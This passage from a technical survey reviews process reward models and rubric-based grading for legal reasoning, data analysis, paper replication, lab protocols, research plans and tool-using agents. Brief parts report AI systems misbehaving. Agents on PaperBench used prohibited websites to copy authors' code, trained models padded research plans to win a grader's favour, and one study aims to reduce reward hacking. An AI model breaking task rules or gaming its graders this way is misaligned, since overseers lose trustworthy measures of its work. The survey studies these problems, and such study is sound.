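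*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) rewards a model for identifying the factors that affect a sentence, such as the amount of money involved, the number of offences and the defendant's attitude toward confessing, and adds a reward for the predicted sentence. *LegalEvolver* (2026) also rewards both the steps and the final answer, but the steps it grades are the model's searches of legal databases, so a good search can earn some reward even when the predicted prison term is wrong. Identifying the factors and finding the right sources do not determine how much each factor should count, so two judges could list the same factors and still choose different sentences.

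### Checking and correcting each step

LEGIT grades a response after the model has finished it. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, check each step and try to repair the bad ones before the model reaches a decision. Their system first lists the points in dispute and then reasons through them. A verifier, which is a PRM, scores each step. The team trained it on three kinds of label:

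- **Correctness:** whether the step fits the facts and follows legal logic, as judged by GPT-4.
- **Progress:** whether the step moves the argument toward a judgment, also as judged by GPT-4.
- **Potential:** the share of sampled continuations from the step that reach the court's decision.

A step's score is the lowest of its scores for correctness, progress and potential, and the system treats a step below 0.5 as an error. For example, a step with 0.9 for correctness, 0.8 for progress and 0.3 for potential scores 0.3 and fails, although its average of 0.67 would pass.

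Like any score based on sampled continuations, potential can penalize a sound step, and in law this can include the losing side's best points. In one of the team's cases, a Hong Kong shirt manufacturer in financial difficulty sold its rights to a quota of 330,000 shirts for $5,500. Two experts valued the rights at $50,000 to $55,000. The company's liquidator asked the court to cancel the sale, but the court refused, partly because prices changed so much that nobody could judge the deal by what happened later. A model would be making a true and important point if it noted that the price was about a tenth of the experts' valuation. But many continuations after that step might side with the liquidator, and the verifier would then learn to mark the step as wrong.

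In a test on 160 hand-labelled steps, the verifier was right about 85.7% of them. Accuracy fell to 83.2% without the progress labels, 80.6% without the correctness labels and 78.3% without the potential labels. With so few steps, the last two figures are too close to show whether correctness or potential labels matter more.

When a step fails, the system assigns it to one of eight error types that legal experts helped define. Each type has its own correction. If a legal principle is misapplied, the system looks up statutes and precedents and rechecks each element. If a claim doesn't match the facts, it traces the claim back to the case materials. If the compensation is wrong, it can run a short program to redo the calculation.

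The team gives the example of a woman who slipped at a Hong Kong railway station and blamed the wet floor. The model first treated the railway company as liable whether or not it had been careless. After the verifier flagged this step, the system looked up the relevant law, which requires only reasonable care. The company had arranged regular inspections, and the floor had been routinely cleaned half an hour before the fall, so the model rejected the claim.

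Shi, Zhu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The scores are the percentage of Hong Kong cases in which the system agreed with the court on whether to support or reject the claim.

| Version | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|
| Full system | 80.27% |
| Verifier replaced by a prompted model | 78.12% |
| Without identifying disputes | 75.95% |
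| Without checking and correcting steps | 74.49% |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 69.49% |

Checking and correcting added 5.78 points, but training a special verifier accounts for only about 2 of them. The last row is hard to interpret. The same base model scored 72.37% when the team simply trained it to predict judgments, so removing one part may have disrupted the others.

In best-of-10 selection, the legal PRM reached 76.82%, while a verifier that graded only final judgments, a PRM trained on general reasoning and a majority vote all scored around 74% to 75%. This test compares step and outcome grading more directly, and step grading's advantage is about two points. The larger gain from correction may come as much from looking up the law as from finding the bad step. Of the eight corrections, the one for misapplied principles, which searches statutes and precedents, mattered most.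 Without it, the score fell to 77.15%.

### When the order of steps matters

Some legal questions have to be answered before others, and *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into its rubrics for Chinese law. The benchmark has 850 questions and about 12,500 rubric items written by legal experts. In its 750 case analyses, graders award points separately for the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes.

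For some questions, a response earns points for its reasoning only if it takes the steps in a set order. In one case, a woman claims that a furniture design copies images she generated with AI. A response can earn 10 points for analysing whether copyright law protects the images, and then 10 more for analysing whether the defendants infringed the copyright. If it discusses infringement first, it gets no points for either step, because there is no copyright to infringe if the law doesn't protect the images.

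For other questions, the order makes no difference. In another case, a man accidentally sends his phone to a repair shop, which refuses to return it, and he sues. The response has to check four requirements for filing a lawsuit, such as whether he has a direct interest in the case and whether he has named a definite defendant. Each check is worth 10 points wherever it appears in the response.

The strongest models scored 6 to 8 points lower on reasoning when the order of the steps counted. The benchmark uses ordered grading for its more complex cases, so their complexity may explain some or all of the drop. A better test would grade the same answers both with and without the order rule.

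A sound argument can also fail under the strict rule. Lawyers often argue in the alternative: "Even if the law protects these images, my client didn't copy them." If the designs are clearly different, a court could reject the claim without deciding whether the law protects the images.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, link rubric items by what depends on what, as Pollock's graph does for conclusions, rather than by their order. If a response probably fails a prerequisite, the items that depend on it lose part of their credit:

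share of credit kept = q + (1 − q) × λ

Here q is the estimated probability that the response meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. Lv and colleagues set λ at 0.2 for strong prerequisites. If protection were a strong prerequisite for infringement, a response that analysed only infringement would keep 2 of its 10 points. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this method, and it scored an average of 75.2 on PLawBench over three training runs. The average was 68.4 when every item counted independently and 65.0 when a failed prerequisite removed all the credit that depended on it. The strictest rule did worst, probably because a grader's mistake about one prerequisite then removes the credit for everything that depends on it.

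### Small pieces of a contract answer

Much legal work involves finding out what a document says, with little argument. For this kind of work, *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) divides answers into "legal data points", each a self-contained piece of information. The team, from Amazon Web Services and the legal technology company Robin AI, interviewed four lawyers about how they review a colleague's work. They found that the lawyers usually check whether each claim in an answer is correct and relevant, then look for anything missing.

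In LeMAJ, a model does the same. One question asks for the payment terms in a contract, and the model produces these labels:

| Data point | Label |
|---|---|
| Payment terms depend on the schedule in the statement of services | Correct |
| Customers who choose invoices must pay within 45 days of receiving one | Correct |
| The order form may set different terms | Irrelevant |
| The supplier may suspend services if payment is late, unless there is a dispute | Missing |

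The answer gets full marks for correctness because none of its points are false. For relevance, two of its three points are useful, and it makes two of the three points it needed, so precision and recall are both 2/3. Unlike LEGIT, this method splits the response into points and adds the points it omitted, so it can catch both false and missing statements.

The third label is questionable. If the order form sets a limit of 15 days, a customer who relies on the 45-day rule will pay late, so a careful lawyer might consider this exception essential.

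Reviewers had the same trouble with relevance. Two legal experts graded answers to 150 questions about contracts, once with a five-point scale and once with the data points. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88, but agreement on relevance rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. These figures appear to be the share of grades that matched, uncorrected for chance. Most of the answers were fully correct, so chance could account for much of the agreement on correctness. Grading with data points seems to help people agree on whether a claim matches the contract, but not on whether the client needed to know it.

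Data points also separate claims from the reasoning that connects them. An answer could describe two clauses accurately and then draw the wrong conclusion about which one prevails. A grader would have to treat that conclusion as its own data point and check it against both clauses.

### The court's reasons as the standard

LEGIT and LegalReasoner both take their standard from court judgments. The main advantage is that this saves expert time. Experts spent an average of three hours on each PLawBench question, and at that rate LEGIT's 24,406 cases would take more than 73,000 hours. Judgments are also detailed, and they are written after a judge has heard both sides.

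But a judgment covers only what the court chose to discuss. A court that finds one element missing may have no reason to decide the others, and an argument that neither party made may not appear. A model that finds a better argument than the lawyers did would get no credit for it under LEGIT.

The court's conclusion on an issue isn't always the only reasonable one. A response that sides with the losing party can earn LEGIT's points for raising the issue but not those for deciding it, even if half of all judges would have agreed with it. A higher court may later overturn the judgment, and a rubric based on it would then reward the wrong answer. Shi, Zhu and colleagues also warn that a model trained on past decisions can inherit the courts' biases. Their cases go back to 1900, so some may rest on law that no longer applies.

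Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court cases that Korean judgments cite for the same point about fraudulent transactions, though each judgment cites only one or two of them. A grader who accepted only the citations in one judgment would reject many valid ones, so the team left citation accuracy out of the score.

Another problem is that the facts also come from the judgment. Lee and colleagues extract them from the whole text. Shi, Zhu and colleagues add facts from the court's reasoning so that the description contains enough to support the decision. They then check that the description doesn't give the result away, but it still reflects the court's decisions about which witnesses to believe and which details matter. A lawyer meeting a new client doesn't have that help. PLawBench tests this situation with 60 questions in which the client leaves out or hides important facts and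 the model has to ask for them.

Another option is to grade without a reference answer. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has a model judge whether legal reasoning is complete, correct, in a sensible order and free of repetition. It reports that reward models trained on such grades worked better in reinforcement learning than rule-based outcome rewards. However, it measured the improvement on the same qualities that its own rewards describe. The judge may also miss the same errors as the model it grades, and these are harder to detect without a court's decision for comparison.

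A developer could also use the court's list of issues to check coverage and ask lawyers which losing arguments were reasonable. The lawyers would need to review only the issues where the response and the court disagreed, which would cost much less than writing every rubric from scratch.

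## Steps in research plans and data analysis

Legal graders can compare a response with a court's judgment, but graders of research plans usually have to assess them before anyone knows how the research will turn out. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new blood test can rule out aortic dissection. A good plan would compare the test with scans in enough patients and keep the doctors who read the scans from seeing the blood results. That plan would still be good if the test proved useless, while a careless plan could reach the right conclusion by luck.

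Waiting for the result is often impractical. Goel, Hazra and colleagues, who work on training models to plan research, say that in medicine it could also be unethical, because a model that is still learning may propose flawed studies.

Research also involves exploration that can look like incompetence. An analyst who guesses the wrong column name in an unfamiliar spreadsheet has made a mistake, but the error message may be the quickest way to learn what the file contains. A grader who fails every step that contains a mistake would discourage such exploration.

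### Harmful and useful errors in data analysis

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, built DataPRM, a PRM for agents that analyse data by writing code. A step is one turn of the analysis, consisting of the agent's reasoning, the code it writes and the result of running it. They found that existing PRMs misjudged two kinds of error.

- **Silent errors:** the code runs without complaint but gives a wrong result. One agent claimed to have drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around proposed roads on a map of deforestation. It saved the image successfully, but the zone wasn't there. A PRM marked the step correct.
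- **Grounding errors:** the agent has a mistaken idea of what the files contain. Another agent asked for a field called "dataset" that didn't exist and got an error message. Existing PRMs often gave low scores to such steps, even in analyses that went on to reach the right answer.

To catch silent errors, DataPRM can run its own code and query documents and images before it grades a step. To avoid punishing useful exploration, it has three grades. A sound step that advances the analysis gets 1, an error the agent can learn from and correct gets 0.5, and an error that leads to a dead end gets 0. Qiu and colleagues justify the middle grade with a formula:

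grade = ½ × progress on the task + ½ × information gained about the data

Using the wrong field name makes no progress but provides some information, so the step gets 0.5. If the other four steps in a five-step analysis are sound, this error lowers the average grade from 1 to 0.9. A score of 0 for the error would lower it to 0.8. Exploratory errors still lower the grade a little, so the agent gains nothing by making mistakes on purpose.

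The team needed labelled steps to train DataPRM. They collected data-analysis files from the code-sharing site GitHub and had a model write questions about many of them. Another model attempted each question four times, and the team kept the attempts only if the final answers were not all the same. A model then drafted labels for the steps and explanations of the errors. Human experts checked the resulting categories of error, and the team added these to the instructions for the model that assigned the final grades. This produced over 7,000 training examples.

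In 100 spot checks, the final grades matched those of human experts 86% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. This version of kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 1 four times as heavily as one between 0 and 0.5. It therefore gives relatively little weight to disagreements about whether an error was correctable, which is the distinction the middle grade is meant to capture.

Qiu and colleagues tested DataPRM by having it choose among 16 attempts by a much larger model. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

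| How the system chose | DABStep | ScienceAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| DataPRM (4 billion parameters) | 40.89 | 25.64 |
| The model that wrote the attempts | 39.77 | 24.36 |
| Most common answer | 38.00 | 23.08 |
| GenPRM (32 billion) | 34.22 | 20.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (72 billion) | 29.11 | 20.51 |

The general PRMs did worse than taking the most common answer. DataPRM did better, but by less than three points on DABStep and by two tasks out of 78 on ScienceAgentBench. A version that could neither run code nor use the middle grade scored 38.89 on DABStep. Running code raised the score to 39.77, and adding the middle grade raised it to 40.89.

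The team also used DataPRM to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Half of the reward came from the final answer and half from the average step grade. When DataPRM's grade for the last step disagreed with the outcome, the outcome replaced that grade. A four-step analysis with a right answer and one correctable error would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.875, or about 0.94. An analysis with three sound steps followed by a wrong answer would earn 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.38.

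The trained model reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two tests of data analysis. Training on outcome rewards alone gave lower accuracy on both, but the paper shows those scores only in a chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. With outcome rewards, the reward stopped rising after about 200 updates and the model's entropy fell to around 0.12. With step grades, the reward kept rising and entropy stayed near 0.18, which suggests the model kept trying different approaches.

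The comparison doesn't show that training benefited from knowing which step was wrong. As with LEGIT's legal rubrics, the step grades were combined into one score for the whole response, so they may have helped only by distinguishing between attempts with the same outcome.

### A paper as a tree of requirements

Replicating a published study takes much longer than a single analysis, but the grader has the original results to compare with. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers and asked them to write code that reproduced the findings, without looking at the original code. A separate computer then ran the code from scratch, which made it harder for an agent to submit results it had typed in rather than computed.

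The grading uses rubric items rather than steps of the agent's work. Each paper has a tree of requirements. The top requirement is to reproduce the paper's main contributions. The branches below it cover each contribution and keep dividing until an expert who knows the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, or leaves. They come in three types, shown here with simplified examples from a paper about predicting what a language model will forget.

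| Type | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The agent has written code to generate a model's predictions on a test set and score them | Source code |
| Execution | The code that tests the method with one component removed has run and recorded its scores | Source code and run log |
| Result match | The recorded scores are lower without that component, as in the paper | Run log and output files |

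Each leaf passes or fails. A branch's score is the weighted average of the items directly below it, with weights set by importance rather than difficulty. Suppose a paper has a main contribution with weight 3 and a minor one with weight 1. If the agent passes two of three equally weighted leaves for the main contribution and none for the minor one, its score is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4, or 50%.

A result-match leaf grades only the outcome of one finding. A careful replication can fail it if the original finding was a fluke, though the agent would still get credit for writing and running the code. Starace and colleagues included the other two leaf types to give this partial credit.

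A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code-development leaves and never runs the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one, and scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48). Code can look right to a grader who reads it and still fail to produce the result, much like the silent errors DataPRM describes.

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so the team built a model grader. It grades each leaf separately, using the paper, the full rubric and the ten most relevant files. To check it, the team had people grade partial replications of five papers and treated those grades as correct. With o3-mini, the grader had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random grading, and cost about $66 per paper. Using o1 raised F1 to 0.84 and the cost to $830. Starace and colleagues caution that the grader is less accurate than an expert,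 can give different grades to the same work, and still needs testing against submissions designed to fool it.

Agents can also get good results by breaking the rules. In 10 of 646 runs, they used websites that the benchmark prohibits, such as those hosting the authors' own code. The team found these runs by searching the agents' logs for forbidden addresses and scored them zero. A grader who saw only the finished code might have missed them.

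The best model in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, but it dates from 2024 and models have improved greatly since. Writing the rubrics is harder to speed up. Each one took several weeks of work with one of the paper's authors, which is feasible for 20 papers but not for the thousands of tasks needed for training.

### Ordered operations in a laboratory protocol

Laboratory protocols already come as numbered instructions, and thousands are public. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used about 12,000 of them to train a model called Thoth. Thoth writes readable instructions and also puts each step in a fixed form with one action, the objects it applies to and the conditions. "Incubate the cells at 37 °C for 30 minutes" becomes *incubate*, *cells*, and *37 °C,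 30 minutes*. A program can then compare the steps with a reference protocol, so training doesn't need a model to grade them.

The reward multiplies two scores, provided that the output has the right format. The first depends on the number of steps:

step-count score = cos(πd ÷ 2M)

Here d is the difference between the number of steps in the protocol and the number in the reference, and M is 60% of the number in the reference, rounded down. If the reference has ten steps, a protocol with twelve steps scores 0.87 and one with sixteen steps scores 0. The score also falls if the steps are too wordy.

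The second score gives up to 1 point for order and up to 1.5 for content. A protocol earns the order point only if its actions match the reference sequence exactly, or if one sequence is the other with some steps left out. For content, the program matches steps by action and compares their objects. It compares conditions only if at least half the objects overlap, since a correct temperature doesn't help if it's applied to the wrong sample. Matched steps earn less the further they are from their place in the reference.

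This design penalizes reordering much more than omission. If a ten-step protocol swaps two different actions, it loses the order point and at least 40% of the maximum reward. If it leaves out the fifth step and gets everything else right, it keeps the order point and loses only about 4%. Sun and colleagues allow omissions because researchers sometimes skip or repeat steps in practice. But the missing step could be the one that washes off a toxic chemical, and the reward does not measure how much each step matters.

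Thoth benefited from the structured reward. When the team instead rewarded similarity to the reference text, the protocols shared slightly more words with the reference but followed its order less closely. One measure of order fell from 73.3 to 52.4, and agreement on objects and conditions fell from 46.6 to 38.7. These measures closely resemble the reward, so they favour the model trained on it, and they do not show whether the experiments would work.

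A reference protocol also describes only one way to do an experiment. GPT-5 averaged 32.8 on Sun and colleagues' measures, far below the older GPT-4o at 48.4. The team says that reasoning models tend to write protocols too complex for laboratory use, but a more detailed protocol would score badly on these measures even if it worked.

*BioProAgent* (2026) counts how many reference steps have a close match in meaning, then has a model judge critical steps, precise conditions, experimental controls, safety and fit with the goal. The second check is needed because two instructions can be similar in meaning but differ in a detail that ruins the experiment. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) has a program compare the written protocol with the system's own plan and flag missing, repeated, unknown or reordered steps. This can catch copying mistakes but not mistakes in the plan. A person also reviews the protocol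 before it is used in the laboratory.

### Criteria for a research plan

A research plan has no original result to match and often no standard order, so the grading criteria usually come from a published paper on the same problem. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had one model read each paper and write research goals, each with a list of requirements and a reference solution. A second model chose the best goal from each paper and cut its list to ten rubric items.

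One goal is to improve the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. Some of its rubric items repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. Others cover things a good researcher might think of unprompted, such as testing each tool in a wide range of uses.

For each item, the grader finds the relevant part of the plan and checks it against seven general guidelines, including whether it is specific, well justified and free of overlooked flaws. The item passes only if that part violates none of them:

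reward = items passed ÷ all items − 1 if the plan breaks the format rules

The format rules include a 750-word limit, because longer plans tend to cover more items and model graders tend to prefer them. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, training with both the items and the guidelines produced plans that passed 29.7% of items, compared with 20.9% for the guidelines alone and 19.8% for the items alone. A plan can easily mention an item such as "compare the blood test with scans", but the guidelines require the grader to check whether the comparison would work.

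The main experiment used a model with 30 billion parameters, and an untrained copy of it did the grading. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. Those plans did better on soundness (72.5%) and expected results (73.4%), but worse on clarity (43.7%) and feasibility (36.4%). The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan.

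The drop in feasibility probably came from the grader. As training went on, it kept giving the plans higher marks for efficient use of money and effort, while a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, gave them lower ones. The two graders' overall scores also diverged after about 120 updates, when the plans began to fill with unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from update 100. Without the stronger grader, they might have mistaken the rising score for progress and kept training.

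A rubric can also be too easy to satisfy. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that in existing datasets a reader could infer 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria from the question alone. A model can meet these criteria by paraphrasing the question. *PaperGym* instead draws the question from a paper's goal and background and bases the criteria on that paper's methods and experiments, which cuts the share of criteria that can be inferred this way to 3.7%.

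Removing the overlap has two drawbacks. It drops checks that a plan obeys the stated constraints, which are useful and which the experts in Goel and colleagues' study gave weight to. Criteria that nobody could guess from the question are also more likely to reflect one team's choices. If the published study of the blood test recruited patients from emergency departments, a rubric based on it might fail an equally good plan that used ambulance crews. On *PaperGym*'s tests of methods and experimental design, even GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored below 40 out of 100. They may have lost some points for reasonable plans that differed from the paper.

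Wang and colleagues use each rubric twice in training. First, the model, which doesn't see the rubric, learns to match the word-by-word predictions of a copy that does. This gives feedback throughout the plan without anyone dividing it into steps. They then train the model with reinforcement learning, basing the reward mainly on the share of criteria the plan meets. Across three small Qwen3 models, the two stages together raised average scores on five benchmarks by 4.8 to 5.6 points, more than either stage alone or the two in reverse order. They don't compare this method with grading each part of a plan separately.

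*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes criteria broader rather than finer, combining lists of 20 to 30 small rubric items into two to five to reduce reward hacking. A model then gains less from mentioning one more point, but the grader has to judge more within each item.

### Judging a whole proposal

Researchers also have to judge proposals as a whole, because a study can meet every criterion and still not be worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could do this for AI safety research by asking them which of two proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. The test had only 92 pairs, so random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%.

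The 77% applies to pairs of proposals chosen to be relatively clear. Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. They then discussed their scores with a partner and could revise them. The benchmark kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

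Researchers who compared proposals written for the same question agreed only 53% of the time before discussing them, barely more than chance. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of strongly confident judgements. More careful reading would resolve some of the disagreements, since one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of them. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from how researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success. Dividing a proposal into smaller pieces would help locate these disagreements, but the researchers would still have to settle them.

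Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. In general, the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was measured on only 18 pairs. The same bias would lead a model grader to score a plan too highly if it paraphrases its question.

Agreement with experts is also only a stand-in for research quality. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different stand-in, the soundness scores that reviewers gave to conference submissions. The team reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from those submissions. The reviewers had read the finished papers, so the results could have influenced their scores, whereas the model has only the proposal.

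*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that people often reverse their judgements of research ideas once someone has carried out the ideas. Its test therefore uses decision points from finished research runs. The model is given the agent's situation and chooses a direction, and the result recorded later determines which choice counts as better. This avoids relying on expert opinion, but it would mislabel a sensible choice that happened to turn out badly.

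## Steps in tasks carried out by AI agents

An AI agent works in turns. The model writes a message, which often includes a call to a tool such as a search engine or a shop's order system. It receives the tool's reply before it writes the next message. Software records where each turn begins and ends, so graders don't have to divide the work into steps. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), for example, treats each complete response from the model as one action, whether it contains reasoning, a tool call or the final answer.

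A grader still has to decide whether each action was a good one. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's agent takes five steps:

1. It searches for the customer's orders and finds a lamp and a kettle.
2. It runs the same search again.
3. It notes the kettle's order number as the one to refund.
4. It issues the refund without checking whether the 30-day return period has ended.
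5. It tells the customer that the money for the lamp is on its way.

Every tool call works, so no error message points to a problem. Step 2 is valid but useless. Step 3 does no harm until the agent uses the wrong number in step 4. Step 4 would be a mistake even with the right number, because the agent hasn't checked the return period.

Agents' mistakes can also be hard to undo. A model can withdraw a false line in a proof, but Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProcessBench* that tool use can have irreversible effects, as when an agent sends a mistaken email or deletes an essential file. To prevent such a mistake, a grader has to judge the action before the agent takes it, without seeing the tool's reply.

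### Labels for an agent's steps

Fan, Chen and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of four existing tests and had five models attempt every task. Experts then labelled all 8,509 steps in the 1,000 attempts, where a step is one message from the agent.

| Source | What the agent does | Steps per attempt (failed / successful) | Wrong steps in failed attempts | Wrong steps in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
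| HotpotQA | Combines facts from several Wikipedia pages | 5.2 / 2.7 | 64.6% | 14.0% |
| GAIA | Researches harder questions using the web and files | 7.8 / 4.0 | 62.6% | 12.4% |
| BFCL | Carries out a series of requests with software tools | 9.6 / 11.5 | 31.9% | 3.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Helps a customer while following a company's policies | 15.8 / 12.6 | 48.0% | 8.0% |

Each step gets one of three labels:

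- **+1:** The step is correct and advances the task. Finding and fixing an earlier mistake also counts.
- **0:** The step is reasonable but has little effect, such as a repeated summary or an attempt to open a web page that turns out to be missing.
- **−1:** The step is wrong or harmful. Examples are misreading a tool's output, breaking a policy, or repeating a failed action without changing anything.

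Steps that depend on a mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something the mistake doesn't affect. The refund example would get +1, 0, −1, −1, −1. If the agent had noticed its mistake at step 5 and cancelled the refund, that step would get +1.

Two experts labelled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They could see labels from three models, which may have made their answers more alike. When a separate group relabelled 100 attempts without seeing the models' labels, they agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. The final labels matched each model's labels on only 67% to 72% of steps, so the experts didn't simply copy the models. The rule about dependent steps also affects agreement, because two experts who find the same first mistake will usually agree on the steps that follow from it.

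The share of correct steps is a poor way to compare agents. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models, succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks and so had fewer steps in which to make mistakes. The position of the first mistake varied with the task. On HotpotQA and GAIA, it was often in the first step, such as a badly formatted tool call. On τ²-Bench, it tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request.

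Fan, Chen and colleagues then tested 20 models as graders. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the experts' label on 81.6% of steps. It did worse at finding the first wrong step, succeeding on 65.8% of attempts, including those where it correctly found no mistake. On the longest quarter of attempts, accuracy at finding the first mistake fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

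Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the models often gave them +1. Whether a search was useful can depend on whether the agent later uses what it found. But the models are instructed to judge each step only on what was known at the time, so they cannot use the later evidence that would settle many of these cases. DataPRM's middle grade, for errors an agent can learn from, has the same problem.

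The team also used the graders to choose among eight attempts at each GAIA task. One method took the first attempt that the grader judged successful. Another took the attempt with the highest share of +1 steps. A third used the verdicts to rule out some attempts and the step labels to choose among the rest. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Grader | Verdict only | Share of +1 steps | Verdict, then steps |
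|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, standard | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended reasoning | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, standard | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, extended reasoning | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 |

Choosing the most common of the eight answers scored 49.1%, and at least one of the eight attempts was right on 77.4% of tasks. Every grader did better with verdicts and steps combined than with verdicts alone. However, the percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, in which case Gemini's gain would be one task and the largest gain eight. The verdict-only method also chose among the passing attempts without ranking them, so another way of breaking ties might have helped too.

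When the graders judged each step independently, without the rule about dependent steps, the score for DeepSeek with extended reasoning fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini's fell from 58.5% to 52.8%. The score for standard DeepSeek rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. The rule may help only graders that can reliably trace which steps depend on a mistake.

### Training a grader on final verdicts

A program can often check whether an agent completed its task. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains graders without any step labels. The grader reads an attempt, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then gives a verdict on the whole attempt. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever labels it gave the steps. Suppose an agent processing a refund enters the wrong order number in step 3.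 A grader that detects the error is more likely to predict that the refund will fail, so rewarding correct verdicts should also train it to check the steps.

On AgentProcessBench, this training improved three small Qwen3 graders' accuracy at finding the first wrong step by 2.5, 4.5 and 5.4 points. The best of them reached 49.1%, compared with Gemini's 65.8%. On ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark, the two graders with 4 billion parameters gained much more, 13.9 and 24.9 points, although the two benchmarks score graders differently, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

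Fan, Cong and colleagues explain the gap by how closely the outcome depends on the steps. They prove a lower bound on how much the grader's written reasoning must reveal about which steps are correct:

information about the steps ≥ A − B − C

- A is the uncertainty about the outcome before the grader starts reasoning.
- B is the uncertainty that comes from the grader's wrong verdicts.
- C is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if someone knew the correct label of every step.

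Suppose half of all attempts succeed and the grader can't tell at first which ones will. A is then 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. If the grader's verdicts are right 90% of the time, B is 0.47 bits. In a maths problem where the step labels determine the outcome, C is 0, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the step labels predict the outcome with only 90% accuracy, C is also 0.47 bits, and the minimum falls to 0.06 bits.

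C is probably larger in agent tasks because an attempt can fail without any step being clearly wrong. The agent may have left out an action, collected too little evidence or spent its time exploring unproductively. For example, a grader could learn that refunds tend to fail when nobody mentions the return period, without learning which step caused the failure.

The paper doesn't measure C directly, but it reports that when verdicts improved, step labels improved less on agent tasks than in mathematics, which fits the explanation. Graders can also learn to predict outcomes by a shortcut. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts improved quickly, but its step labels improved at first and then got worse.

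### Joining step and outcome rewards

A grader's step labels can also help train the agent itself, usually alongside a reward for the final result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, simply add the two. After each action, a PRM looks at the action and what happened next, such as a user's reply or an error message. It votes several times, and each vote is +1, 0 or −1. If o is the outcome and r₁ to rₘ are the votes, then

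reward for the step = o + (r₁ + … + rₘ) ÷ m

Suppose success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and an action gets votes of +1, +1 and 0. Its reward is 1 + 2/3, or 1.67, if the task succeeds, and 0.67 if it fails.

Training then compares the rewards of actions with the same step number in different attempts at a task. For example, it compares the third action in one attempt with the third action in the others, even though one agent may still be searching while another is ready to issue a refund. Grouping actions taken in similar situations would be fairer, but Wang, Chen and colleagues found such situations hard to identify in practical settings such as a command line.

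Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, join the rewards differently. Their agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A program can check the final answer against a known one, so "non-verifiable" in the title refers to the searches along the way, which have no reference answer. A PRM chooses the criteria that apply to each search, such as relevance or correctness, and gives the share of available points it earned. The reward is

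reward for the step = step score + outcome − 1

A search that earns 6 of 8 points has a step score of 0.75. Its reward is 0.75 if the final answer is right (0.75 + 1 − 1) and −0.25 if it is wrong (0.75 + 0 − 1). Xu and colleagues assume that the average step score and the success rate are both about one half, in which case subtracting 1 keeps the average reward near zero. The subtraction also means that no step in a failed attempt can earn a positive reward.

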